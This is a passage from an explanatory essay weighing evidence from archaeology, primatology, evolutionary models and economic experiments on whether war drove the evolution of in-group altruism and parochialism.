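By the time ethnographers studied them, many foragers lived under states or beside stronger farming peoples. The Mbuti of central Africa, who had no wars in the twentieth century, in some places got up to 60% of their calories from trade with farmers. The Semai of Malaysia, also famous for peace, seem to have feared their powerful neighbours. Glowacki argues that we can learn little from such peoples about how foragers behaved when all their neighbours were foragers too.

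Bowles adds that early people often lived on coasts and rivers, which farmers later took over. Settled foragers in such places sometimes fought a great deal, and Fry and Söderberg left them out of their study. Bowles also thinks that the unstable Pleistocene climate forced groups to migrate and brought strangers into conflict.

The same caution applies to warlike peoples such as the Yanomamo of South America. Writers who argue that war is ancient often cite them, but they grow crops and have been affected by states and colonists. Hunger doesn't always lead to war, because people can also trade, share or marry into other groups. Glowacki cites a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile valley in which the earlier, sparser populations had more violent injuries than the later, denser ones. This counts against the idea that war began only when people became crowded. It also means a site such as Jebel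 Sahaba may reflect an unusually violent time and place.

### What can skeletons show?

At Jebel Sahaba, archaeologists excavated the remains of 61 people who died more than 13,000 years ago. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues re-examined the bones under a microscope and found over 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed (*New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, 2021). Glowacki reports that 41 of the 61 people had injuries. Some wounds had healed, so those victims had survived earlier violence, and Crevecoeur's team suggests that the injuries came from a series of raids or ambushes.

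The reanalysis strengthens the case for repeated violence, but it does not give a new estimate of deaths due to war. The 41 injured people cannot all be counted as war deaths, because some of the wounds had healed. The cemetery also does not show whether anyone lost land.

The deaths at Nataruk, in Kenya, more closely resemble the decisive defeats in Bowles's model. Archaeologists found the remains of 27 people who died there about 10,000 years ago. Of 12 largely intact skeletons, ten had lethal injuries, including arrow wounds and crushed bones, and several people may have died with their limbs bound. Glowacki interprets this as evidence of a massacre. But one massacre cannot show how many people in the region died in war over a generation, or whether the victors had more altruists than their victims.

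Even clear evidence of killing often doesn't show who the attackers were. Mole, Sealy and colleagues (2024), in *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, describe a group burial in South Africa from shortly before Europeans first arrived. Three young people had holes in their skulls that suggest violent deaths. The holes were probably made by a blade at least 11 centimetres long and 5 wide, but the attackers could have been neighbours, strangers or relatives.

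The African record is much sparser before about 15,000 years ago. Most sites have yielded only teeth or fragments of bone, so the lack of known massacres is weak evidence of peace. The injuries that have been found are hard to interpret. According to *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*, most injuries on human fossils from the Middle and Upper Pleistocene show signs of healing.

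Glowacki roughly estimates that 20 to 30 of 61 injured Palaeolithic (Old Stone Age) skeletons belonged to victims of violence between groups. He assumes that such violence caused the same share of injuries then as it did of killings among recent foragers. The estimate goes further than the evidence allows, because some of the injuries may have been accidental and researchers dispute what share of killings were acts of war.

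### How different were neighbouring groups?

Bowles's F_ST figures come from 18 estimates for foragers, 15 of which compare peoples who speak different languages. He thinks this is the right comparison because wars were probably most common where an expanding people met its neighbours. But the groups in his simulation with Choi are neighbours within a single language area. If most early wars were between groups like these, an F_ST of 0.075 is probably too high.

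According to *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals*, Langergraber and colleagues (2011) found that human groups differ genetically from one another about as much as chimpanzee groups do. Unusually large genetic differences between groups therefore cannot explain why humans cooperate so much more than chimpanzees.

*Male-Mediated Gene Flow in Patrilocal Primates* gives F_ST values of 0.025 to 0.028 for neighbouring groups of western chimpanzees in one area. If early human neighbours differed by only 0.025, and the other central estimates stayed the same, the largest net loss at which war could sustain altruism would fall from 0.09 to about 0.03, which is still a substantial sacrifice.

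Bowles had already suggested that war might have favoured altruism in other animals too. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* offers a different explanation, based on a model in which cooperation can do better the more common it is. Two species with similar groups can therefore settle at very different levels of cooperation.

Learned habits can also differ more between groups than genes do. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compared 49 cultural traits across the Turkana, who herd livestock in Kenya, and other ethnic groups. Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but was at most 0.058 between clans and between territorial sections. Wars between ethnic groups could therefore sustain more self-sacrifice if altruism is learned than if it is inherited, but learned altruism would have less of an advantage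 in feuds between clans.

### Did humans inherit war from apes?

Researchers who think war has deep roots believe it shaped human evolution. Some trace it to the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, which lived 6 to 9 million years ago, and others think it evolved later in the human line. Researchers who think its roots are shallow regard war as a by-product of recent changes, such as settled life, farming and hierarchy.

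Chimpanzees provide the main animal evidence that war has deep evolutionary roots. Wilson and Glowacki (2017) report in *Violent Cousins* that 62 of 99 killings at long-term study sites took place between communities. Such killings caused between 4% and 13% of deaths in three communities, close to many of Bowles's estimates for foragers. Winners can also gain territory. The Ngogo community in Uganda enlarged its range by 22% after killing 13 outsiders in ten years.

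But these attacks involve little self-sacrifice. Attackers typically outnumbered their victim by eight to one, and just over half of the victims were infants. Glowacki likewise describes forager raids as small attacks with little risk to the attackers. A long history of such raids would favour people who could judge the odds and stay together, but give little advantage to people willing to die for each other. How long war has existed therefore does not show whether it favoured altruism.

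Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and nobody has reported a killing between bonobo groups. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), whose work Glowacki cites, documented long periods in which members of different groups groomed each other and shared food. But at one site, physical aggression occurred in 35% of encounters between groups.

Glowacki argues that neither chimpanzees nor bonobos are a reliable guide to early humans. The two species separated only 1.5 to 2.5 million years ago and now behave very differently. Even among chimpanzees, eastern populations tend to kill more often than western ones. The human line has had at least 6 million years to change since it split from theirs.

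Glowacki makes a similar complaint about how both sides use foragers. Writers on one side cite peoples who lived under the power of states as naturally peaceful, while some on the other describe early war as constant. Most recorded foragers fought at least occasionally, but many also traded, intermarried and made peace. In southern Africa, people exchanged eggshell beads over more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago. In the Andaman Islands, enemies ended feuds with a ceremony in which they wept together and exchanged weapons. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming, and probably as old as our species.

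He also argues that war could have been rare and still have shaped human evolution. That is plausible for skill in raiding and for heroism, but for general altruism the number of deaths still matters.

### How much could the answer change?

War caused a tenth or more of deaths in many of the forager populations that Bowles studied, and his average changes little when he removes disputed cases. The data are much weaker on how much neighbouring groups differed. They provide no estimate of λ_A, the effect of altruists on the chance of winning, which Bowles acknowledges researchers have no way to measure for foragers.

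These gaps make a large difference. If war caused 5% of deaths, F_ST was 0.04, as in Arnhem Land, and λ_A was 1, altruism could survive a net loss of at most about 0.8%, compared with 9% on the central estimates. If victory depended mostly on numbers, surprise or better weapons, and altruists added nothing to these, λ_A would be close to zero, and even very deadly wars would have done almost nothing to spread altruism.

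## Can altruism within groups evolve without war?

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, altruists gain an evolutionary advantage only when their group takes land from another. In other models, some of which include no fighting, altruists benefit in other ways, for example from living near relatives, dealing repeatedly with the same partners, or surviving a drought together.

Competition between groups doesn't have to involve hostility. If one band survives a drought and its children later settle the land of a band that died out, the first band has replaced the second without harming it. We can therefore ask of each model whether helping insiders depends on harming outsiders, or only on some groups doing better than others.

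### Helping neighbours of the same colour

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, simulated agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent inherits one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and a rule for whether to help neighbours of other colours. It can therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own colour, or only other colours.

In each period, a newcomer with random traits arrives on an empty site. Every agent then has a 12% chance of reproducing, minus one percentage point for each neighbour it helps and plus three for each neighbour that helps it. Offspring settle on an empty site next to their parent and inherit its traits, with a 0.5% chance of mutation in each trait. Finally, every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

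After 2,000 periods, about three-quarters of the agents help only their own colour. If strategies were random, a quarter would.

Cooperation spreads because offspring live next to their parents. A helper with four helpful neighbours of its own colour has a 20% chance of reproducing (12 + 12 − 4), while an agent in a region where nobody helps has a 12% chance. A selfish mutant among helpers has a 24% chance, but its offspring settle beside it and are selfish too. Soon most of their neighbours are selfish, and helpful regions outgrow them.

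Colour matters where two regions meet. Suppose agents on one side help only their own colour, agents on the other side help everyone, and each agent on the border has three neighbours of its own colour and one of the other. An agent that helps only its own colour has a 21% chance of reproducing, because it receives help from four neighbours and gives it to three. An agent that helps everyone has a 17% chance, because it receives help from three neighbours and gives it to four. Favouritism therefore spreads without any fighting, since agents can do nothing worse to outsiders than refuse to help them.

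Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, objects that the model adds little to our understanding of ethnocentrism because most of an agent's neighbours are its clones. This is a good reason not to treat the simulation as an account of ethnic prejudice, since helping clones is an extreme case of helping kin. But it does not affect the narrower point that altruism toward insiders can evolve among agents who cannot attack anyone.

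### Belligerence and bravery

Lehmann and Feldman model war between groups that each have N men and N women. A man's belligerence leads his group to attack, and his bravery helps it to win. A share m of each generation moves to another group.

For each trait, Lehmann and Feldman calculate how much it can cost a man and still spread. The cost is the loss in his expected reproduction, and for bravery he pays it only when there is a battle. The effect is how much the group's chance of attacking, or of winning, would rise if all its men had the trait. If winners replace all the losers and groups are large, their conditions simplify to

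Belligerence: cost / effect < 2u(1 − m) / (N[1 − (1 − m)²])

Bravery: cost / effect < 4(1 − m) / (N[1 − (1 − m)²])

Here u is the attacker's chance of winning. With 50 men in a group, 10% migration and even odds in battle, the limits are about 0.09 for belligerence and 0.38 for bravery. Bravery that raises a group's chance of victory by 10 percentage points could therefore spread even if being brave in a battle reduced a man's expected reproduction by almost 4%. With 25% migration, it could spread only if the reduction were less than about 1.4%.

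Selection favours bravery more strongly than belligerence, partly because bravery also helps a group that is under attack. In this model, self-sacrifice in battle therefore depends on some groups attacking others, but a man's courage can be useful even if he is not belligerent himself.

The result also depends on relatedness. Choi and Bowles suggested that kin selection was not important in their simulation, but Lehmann and Feldman argue that relatedness is crucial, because people who stay in small groups end up living among relatives. In the example above, ignoring relatedness would lower the limit for belligerence from about 0.09 to 0.02. Selection can therefore favour bravery in men even if victory brings them no extra mates, provided their female relatives gain land.

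Lehmann and Feldman's model may make bravery look easier to evolve than it is, because it assumes that fathers determine how their sons behave. A father has less to lose genetically from a son's death than the son does. If the sons decided for themselves, selection for bravery could be half as strong.

García and van den Bergh (2011), in *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection*, also treat altruism towards insiders and hostility towards outsiders as separate behaviours. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* reports that the two evolve together in this model, as they do in Choi and Bowles's, but this doesn't show that altruism requires hostility.

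The kind of resource that groups compete for also affects how much cooperation helps them fight. In *The Evolution of Tribalism* (Seltzer, 2019), simulated herders need pasture, which is spread across the land, and water, which comes from scattered wells. More cooperative tribes can drive other tribes away from the wells. Cooperation gives more of an advantage in fights over wells than over open grassland, because wells are easier to seize and defend. Scarcity increased conflict, especially when resources were clustered, and conflict favoured cooperation even when the most altruistic warriors were more likely to die.

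The people who fight for a group may not be the same people who help it in peacetime. *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favours polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2022) models the evolution of helping at home alongside raiding and bravery. In the model, the population often splits into people who raid and fight and people who do neither. If helping and fighting compete for a person's effort, some people produce the group's resources and others only defend them and steal more. This is nearly the opposite of a population of parochial altruists, although the raiders still depend on the helpers.

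### Helping because others will help back

People may also help insiders because they expect something in return. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed this idea, which they called bounded generalised reciprocity. It is generalised because any member of the group may return the favour, not only the person helped, and bounded because people expect this only within the group.

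Suppose that helping an insider takes 1 unit of resources, and that a member with a reputation for meanness would lose 20 units of help from others. Helping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that other members would find out about a refusal. Helping by default is safer, because unnecessary help wastes only 1 unit while a refusal that others discover loses 20. Outsiders are not part of this exchange, so members have no similar reason to help them.

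On this account, people can favour insiders without wanting to hurt anyone else. It also predicts that people should show less favouritism if they know that insiders cannot learn of their generosity or their group membership. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues tested this theory alongside group selection theory in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, using a game that separates helping one's group from harming another.

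*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated interactions did not sustain cooperation unless groups also competed. It was testing a common explanation of how such a psychology could have evolved, which is that early humans lived in small groups and met the same people repeatedly, so selection favoured treating every insider as a future partner.

### Why repeated dealings fail on their own

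In the game that Efferson and colleagues model, two players each hold 1 unit. The first player can give any part of it to the second, and the gift doubles in value. The second then gives something back, which also doubles. If the players meet repeatedly, each starts every round with a new unit.

A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's latest gift:

- An escalator answers with a larger gift when possible, so two escalators end up giving everything.
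- A de-escalator answers with a smaller gift, so two de-escalators end up giving nothing.
- An ambiguous reciprocator answers small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, so two of them settle in between.

When Efferson and colleagues rule out ambiguous reciprocators, escalators often take over and last. Escalators also often take over at first if ambiguous reciprocators are allowed, but cooperation later collapses.

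For example, suppose everyone is a forgiving escalator, who answers a gift of 0 with 0.6 and a gift of 1 with 1, with answers rising evenly in between. Partners then give everything, and each earns 2 per round. A mutant then appears who also answers 0 with 0.6 but answers 1 with only 0.9. In the long run, the mutant gives about 0.89 per round and its partner gives about 0.95. The mutant earns 2.02, slightly more than escalators earn with each other.

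If the escalators are stricter and respond to 0 with only 0.2, the same mutant earns just 1.92. But strict and forgiving escalators all give everything to each other, so they behave identically. Selection therefore does little to keep the population strict, and chance can make it more forgiving. In the simulations, even a tiny change can let ambiguous reciprocators invade. De-escalators then replace them, and hardly anyone gives anything.

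Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference, and neither does quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them. Cutting migration almost to zero increases cooperation only slightly.

This is a serious problem for the idea that repeated dealings between two people can explain cooperation, but it may not refute Yamagishi's theory. The simulated players respond only to their current partner's last gift. They can't leave a mean partner or warn other people about him, whereas in Yamagishi's theory people protect their reputations because of gossip and exclusion. Cooperation might be more stable in a model that included both.

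### Why group competition also fails, and why the combination works

Efferson and colleagues also simulate competition between 40 groups of 24 people, without repeated interactions. The group with more resources is more likely to win. Cooperation inside groups evolves only if few people migrate, resources strongly affect who wins, and people migrate before they play the game.

The third condition matters because people take their gains with them when they move. If a third of a cooperative group leaves after the game, their gains go to other groups, including rivals. Cooperation also gives a group less of an advantage over opponents descended from it, because they are likely to be cooperative too.

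When groups compete and their members also interact repeatedly, cooperation often exceeds the sum of what the two processes produce separately. Efferson and colleagues call this super-additive cooperation. Repeated interactions let escalators prosper, and group competition helps keep them from collapsing. A group in which ambiguous reciprocators have spread produces less, so it is more likely to lose to a group whose members still give everything.

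Small differences between groups can be enough for this. In the simulations, only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies lies between groups, which is similar to many of the genetic differences Bowles found among foragers. Cooperation can sometimes spread even if two-thirds of each group migrates every generation and groups never move away from their neighbours.

People in the model evolve to give outsiders small opening gifts and to return less than outsiders give them. They can't evolve hatred, because the worst they can do to an outsider is give nothing. That isn't costly hostility, since they keep the money. The competition between groups can represent a war, a contest for a limited resource, or the spread of one group's culture at the expense of another's. Cooperation in this model therefore requires some groups to win and others to lose, but it doesn't require anyone to be killed.

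Efferson and colleagues also point out that we could not infer how strongly group selection favoured cooperation from only how often early groups fought and how many people died. We would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

To compare the model with real behaviour, Efferson and colleagues ran the game among the Perepka and the Ngenika, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostility between them. Participants knew whether their partner belonged to their own people, but not who the partner was.

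Each player received 5 kina, about half a high daily wage for a local labourer. If both players gave everything, each ended with 10 kina. If the first gave everything and the second gave nothing back, the first ended with nothing and the second with 15. There was only one round. The second player chose a response to each possible gift from 0 to 5 kina before learning what the first player had given.

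The 73 players who moved first gave more to insiders than to outsiders. The odds of a larger gift were about six times as high when the partner was an insider. The 70 who moved second, on average, answered an insider's gift with a larger one and an outsider's gift with a smaller one. This pattern also evolved in the simulations that combined repeated dealings with group competition.

The match supports the combined model, but bounded generalised reciprocity also predicts more generosity towards insiders. The result counts against repeated dealings as the sole explanation only because Efferson and colleagues' simulations predict that such dealings would make insiders ungenerous to each other. If gossip and exclusion would keep insiders cooperative, the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. It still suggests that people can strongly favour insiders over a group with which they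 have no remembered conflict.

### Sharing food and limiting the number of wives

An altruist's disadvantage also depends on how strongly food and status affect the number of children people have. If a group shares its food, someone who spent the day helping others still gets a meal. Monogamy makes it harder for a successful man to have more children by taking more wives. Bowles calls such practices reproductive levelling.

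In Bowles's 2006 model, a group pools a share t of everyone's gains and divides it equally. This reduces the altruist's disadvantage from c to (1 − t)c. If the disadvantage is 6% without sharing, pooling two-thirds of gains reduces it to 2%. Bowles takes two-thirds as a plausible value of t and one-third as a more cautious one, based on studies of food sharing among foragers.

With levelling, altruism spreads if

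F_ST / (1 − F_ST) > [(1 − t)c − b/n] / (2kλ_A) − 1/n

The other symbols have the same meanings as in Bowles's later calculation, with the benefit b of altruism added. He uses an F_ST of 0.076, one decisive contest every seven generations, 32 people of one generation in a group, and a benefit of 0.05. These values give the following limits on the original cost:

| Share of gains pooled | Largest cost if λ_A = 1 | Largest cost if λ_A = ½ |
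|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| One-third | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds | 10.2% | 5.3% |

If group members pool two-thirds of their gains, altruism can survive even when altruists give up three times as much. But sharing alone does not make altruism spread. Without contests between groups, altruists would still have fewer children than selfish members and would disappear, though more slowly than without sharing. Bowles assumes that everyone finds it worthwhile to follow the sharing rule, so the calculation leaves out the effort of making selfish people comply.

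Bowles defines the contests in this model to include environmental challenges in which groups never meet, as well as wars. If altruists make their group more likely to survive a drought, altruism can spread just as it would through conquest. During the late Pleistocene, average temperatures varied by as much as 8°C within two centuries, so environmental crises may have been common.

It is hard to say how much altruism droughts and other climate shocks would have favoured. Bowles estimated the frequency of contests between groups from evidence about war, not climate, and nobody knows how much altruists improved a group's chance of surviving a drought. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* names raising children together and the need to cooperate in finding food as two other possible sources of human cooperation. Either could make helping valuable without an enemy, but a model would still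 have to explain why people who took help and gave none did not have more children than those who helped.

Groups can also become different from each other peacefully, so altruists can end up living together without first winning a war. When a village splits, people may leave with companions they trust. Bowles calculates that if a departing leader recognises people like himself only 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the two new groups will differ as much as randomly chosen groups of 100 people. If he recognises them 30% of the time, they will differ as much as random groups of about 11.

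### Which results depend on the assumptions?

In all the models that produce altruism, the benefits go disproportionately to other altruists. This can happen when clones live side by side, when relatives stay in their group, or when more cooperative groups replace less cooperative ones. Models that let people treat insiders and outsiders differently also tend to produce favouritism, because outsiders are less likely to be altruists or to return the favour.

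Whether hostility evolves depends much more on what the modeller allows.

| Model | How helping or bravery spreads | Worst treatment of outsiders | Does it need violence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Bowles | Winners take land | Killing | Yes |
| Hammond and Axelrod | Offspring live near parents | Refusing help | No |
| Lehmann and Feldman | Winners take land or mates | Conquest | Yes |
| Efferson and colleagues | Repeated dealings and group competition | Giving nothing | No |
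| Bowles, with levelling | More altruistic groups survive contests | Elimination in a hostile contest | No |

These models show that altruism within groups can evolve without war, but not how it evolved in humans. A model in which people can gain only through conquest cannot show whether they would have become generous in some other way, and a model in which the worst they can do is refuse help cannot show whether they would have become hostile. A fairer test would let people help, refuse help or attack, and let groups gain land either by conquest or by surviving hard times.

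## Do people help their own group, harm outsiders, or both?

In several of the models in the last section, people end up favouring insiders but have no wish to hurt anyone else. Psychologists and economists test whether real people are like this by giving them money and recording how they divide it between insiders and outsiders.

### Groups with nothing behind them

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to learn how little people need in common before they favour each other. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe his procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters told each boy privately that he was, for example, an "overestimator" or a member of the Klee group, but they had assigned him at random. Each boy then divided money between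 two other boys. He knew their groups but not who they were, and he could give nothing to himself. Psychologists call a group with a label but no history or shared interests a minimal group.

According to Lumen Learning's psychology textbook, the boys usually divided the money evenly between two members of the same group, but favoured the insider when dividing it between an insider and an outsider.

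Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reproduces one of the tables that researchers use. It offers 13 pairs of payments, including these five:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider receives | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Outsider receives | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Insider's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A boy who wants the most for his own group should give the insider 19, even though the outsider then gets 25. If he instead gives the insider 7 and the outsider 1, he gives up 12 units of the insider's money to put the insider 6 ahead of the outsider.

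In the full table, each step to the left takes 1 unit from the insider and 2 from the outsider. In the formula from the first section, where α is the weight a person gives to insiders and γ the weight given to outsiders, each step changes the value of the outcome by −α − 2γ. A step is worth taking only if γ is below −α/2. Someone with an α of 0.5 would need a γ below −0.25, so he would have to count the outsider's loss as a considerable gain.

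*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) found that the wish for a bigger lead over the other group most clearly affected the boys' choices, even when it left their own group with less money. This average effect, which looks like hostility, may come from a few people with a strong wish to win or from many with a weak one.

Blank classified 32 people by the aim that best explained their choices. He used two versions of a shortened table, one with the insider's and outsider's rows swapped. Someone who wants equality picks the middle of both, while someone who wants the biggest lead for the insider picks opposite ends.

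About half of the 32 participants aimed mainly for equality, though Blank notes that random choices can look the same. Seven aimed mainly for the biggest lead for their own group. Between six and seven mainly chose the lowest combined payment for the two groups, which is hard to explain as either loyalty or hatred. Across the whole sample, the average preference for a bigger lead was too small to distinguish from zero. In this small sample, only a minority regularly accepted less to get ahead.

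That minority may have acted without hating anyone. Tajfel later argued, in what became social identity theory, that people draw some of their self-esteem from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. A boy who has only a table of payments to go on may treat the task as a contest and try to win it.

People may favour those who resemble them even when nobody has mentioned groups. *Group bias and discrimination* describes a study by Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) that tests this. If they do, some of Tajfel's boys may have favoured others because they shared a taste in paintings, not because they belonged to the same group. Later experimenters openly assigned groups by coin toss and still found favouritism, but similarity could explain that too, because members of each group had the same coin result in common.

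Favouritism in minimal groups may also be a poor guide to prejudice between real ones. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, found that a racially diverse sample of children favoured their own minimal group, as usual, but those who did so more strongly did not show a stronger preference for a racial group. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan for a large international study that would extend the comparison to how adults treat first cousins and compatriots.

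### When does favouritism grow?

The boys in Tajfel's experiments gave up nothing by favouring their own group, so their favouritism was not altruism. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined 212 experiments on whether people will give up something of their own more readily for insiders than for outsiders. They found that people will, but the difference is small to medium.

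Researchers usually express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The average d was 0.32. It was 0.19 when one person decided how much to give and the other had no say, and 0.42 when each person's outcome also depended on what the other did. If gifts to both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random gift to an insider is larger than a random gift to an outsider about 55% of the time when d is 0.19, and about 62% of the time when d is 0.42.

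Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew they belonged to the same group. Imagawa, Nishina and Mifune explain how researchers test this in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*. In one condition, both players know they share a group. In the other, only the participant knows this. Bounded generalised reciprocity predicts less generosity in the second condition, whereas someone who simply likes insiders should be equally generous in both.

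The difference suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect something back. But *Beyond Reciprocity* offers another explanation, that people place more value on trusting an insider for its own sake when both know about the bond. Many people would find loyalty more rewarding when the other person recognises it.

Small changes in how an experiment presents groups also affect how much people discriminate. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton, which found that people in minimal groups discriminate more if they believe they chose their group or share its fate. It also found that reminders of loyalty or competition increase discrimination, while reminders of equality reduce it.

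### Compatriots in 42 countries

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested how people treat their compatriots. Their 18,411 participants came from countries with about 73% of the world's population. Each participant made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. For each decision, participants started with 10 units and could give any number to their partner, who had the same choice. Each unit given doubled in value. Some partners were compatriots, some foreigners, and some strangers of unknown nationality.

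People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect size was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Most participants played for imaginary money, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid a randomly chosen part of the sample, and payment had no detectable effect on favouritism.

Favouritism varied far more between individuals than between countries. Its standard deviation was 1.25 between people in the same country and 0.13 between countries. If we square these figures, as we would to calculate F_ST, about 1% of the variance is between countries. Competition between nations could hardly favour or eliminate a trait that differs so little between them. These figures don't measure how much forager groups differed, and Romano and colleagues note that earlier studies of less industrialised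 societies found larger differences.

Findings about modern countries also conflict. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) found favouritism towards minimal groups in all 20 countries they studied, but its strength varied with the country's individualism and the effectiveness of its government. Romano and colleagues, however, found no link between government effectiveness and favouritism towards compatriots. Nationality already means something to people before an experiment, whereas a minimal group does not, which may explain the difference.

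Romano and colleagues also told participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. If people favour insiders to protect their reputations, they should do so more when others can see their choices. Participants gave slightly more to everyone in public, but the gap between compatriots and others did not change. This counts against the idea that favouritism occurs only when insiders are watching. The test is weak, though, because a pseudonym hides the giver's identity from the people whose opinion he cares about. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and those expectations were correlated with favouritism.

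If people dislike foreigners, they should give them less than they give strangers of unknown nationality. Romano and colleagues concluded that participants were favouring compatriots, not penalising foreigners. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) had reached a similar conclusion. But the worst participants could do in the 42-country game was give nothing, and the researchers say the game may not be ideal for studying the wish to harm.

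### Paying to help, with or without harm

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, designed a game to separate the two motives. Two groups of three people play against each other. Each player can keep his money, pay to help his group, or pay the same amount to help his group and harm the other one. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, later used these payoffs:

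| Choice | Player | Each of the two other insiders | Each of the three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +€40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help insiders only | +€20 | +€20 | 0 |
| Help insiders and harm outsiders | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 |

Helping costs the player €20 and raises his group's total from €40 to €60. Harming outsiders costs nothing extra, so even a slight dislike of them is a reason to choose the last row.

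Halevy and colleagues compared this game with an older version that leaves out the middle row, so players can help their group only by harming the other. In the older version, players put about 30% of what they could give into this harmful option. When they could also help without harming, they put in only about 6%, and they gave more in total. Most of the apparent aggression in the older game therefore came from people who wanted to help their own side and had no harmless way to do it.

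Later experimenters first tried to create a grudge between the groups. For several rounds, players could help their own group only by harming the other. The experimenters then added a way to help without harming, and Weisel and Böhm report that players still strongly preferred it.

### Rivals with a history

A few rounds in a laboratory can't produce the ill feeling between real rivals, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs. They matched each fan's group with a group of fans of the same club, an ordinary opponent, or a traditional rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund fans.

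Real fans were more aggressive than the students in earlier studies. When they could help their group without harming the other, 56% did so, but 23% chose to harm the other group. They were no more likely to harm traditional rivals than to harm fans of their own club, which hatred of the rival club cannot explain. Some fans may have wanted to win whatever game they were playing, as Tajfel's boys perhaps did.

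Weisel and Böhm also tested a version in which nobody could do any harm. A player who paid to help his group could choose whether outsiders also received €20 each, at no extra cost to himself. Rivalry mattered in this version: 60% of fans helped only their own side against a traditional rival, compared with 35% overall.

The same pattern appeared among 1,550 German students who supported one of four mainstream parties. The researchers matched some of them with supporters of the National Democratic Party, a far-right party whose values the students found morally objectionable. When the students could harm these opponents, about half of those who paid to help their own side did so. When the only choice was whether to let the opponents share a benefit, 85% refused.

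These two figures do not fit the formula from the first section. In both versions, the two ways of helping insiders cost the player the same amount and benefit insiders equally, so the choice between them should depend only on the sign of γ. A player with a negative γ should harm outsiders in one version and withhold help from them in the other. Each student played a randomly assigned version, so the two figures should have been about equal.

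People evidently regard taking €20 from someone as worse than failing to give them €20. Weisel and Böhm suggest this may reflect a general tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions. They note that most studies of the difference, including theirs, took place in Western societies. The evidence from minimal groups is less consistent, and Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that some studies find no such difference.

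In Choi and Bowles's simulation, a parochial person gives up trade with other groups, so everyday parochialism there is closer to withholding help than to active harm. But the fans and students gave up nothing by excluding their rivals. An experiment would have to make people give something up for excluding rivals to show whether they are parochial in Choi and Bowles's sense.

### Does war make people more cooperative?

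Studies of war survivors also test the prediction that conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviews nearly 20 studies from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence tended to cooperate more in their local communities afterwards, for instance by taking part in community groups. Some evidence suggested that this cooperation was mainly for their own group, but it was weaker than the evidence that they cooperated more in general.

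Survivors' community participation is better evidence that people help their own group than that they harm outsiders, as were the results from the Nyangatom of Ethiopia. A person can join a village committee without any feelings about another group, so participation does not show how survivors treat former enemies.

As with the Nyangatom, these people were not exposed to violence at random. Attackers may target people who were already active in their communities, and those with weaker ties may be the first to leave. If war does change people, it does so within a lifetime, which is too fast for genetic selection. People might have evolved to respond to war in this way, or they might learn from experience that they need their neighbours.

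### One trait or two?

Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune argued in *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?* (2016) that the experimental evidence does not support parochial altruism as a single trait. Much of the evidence above supports their view. When people can help insiders without harming outsiders, most do so, and favouritism weakens when a partner does not know that the two belong to the same group.

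Generosity and favouritism also vary separately. In Romano and colleagues' 42-country study, Bolivians gave away 49% of their units on average and Venezuelans 47%, but Venezuelans favoured compatriots about three times as strongly. Countries differed much more in generosity than in favouritism.

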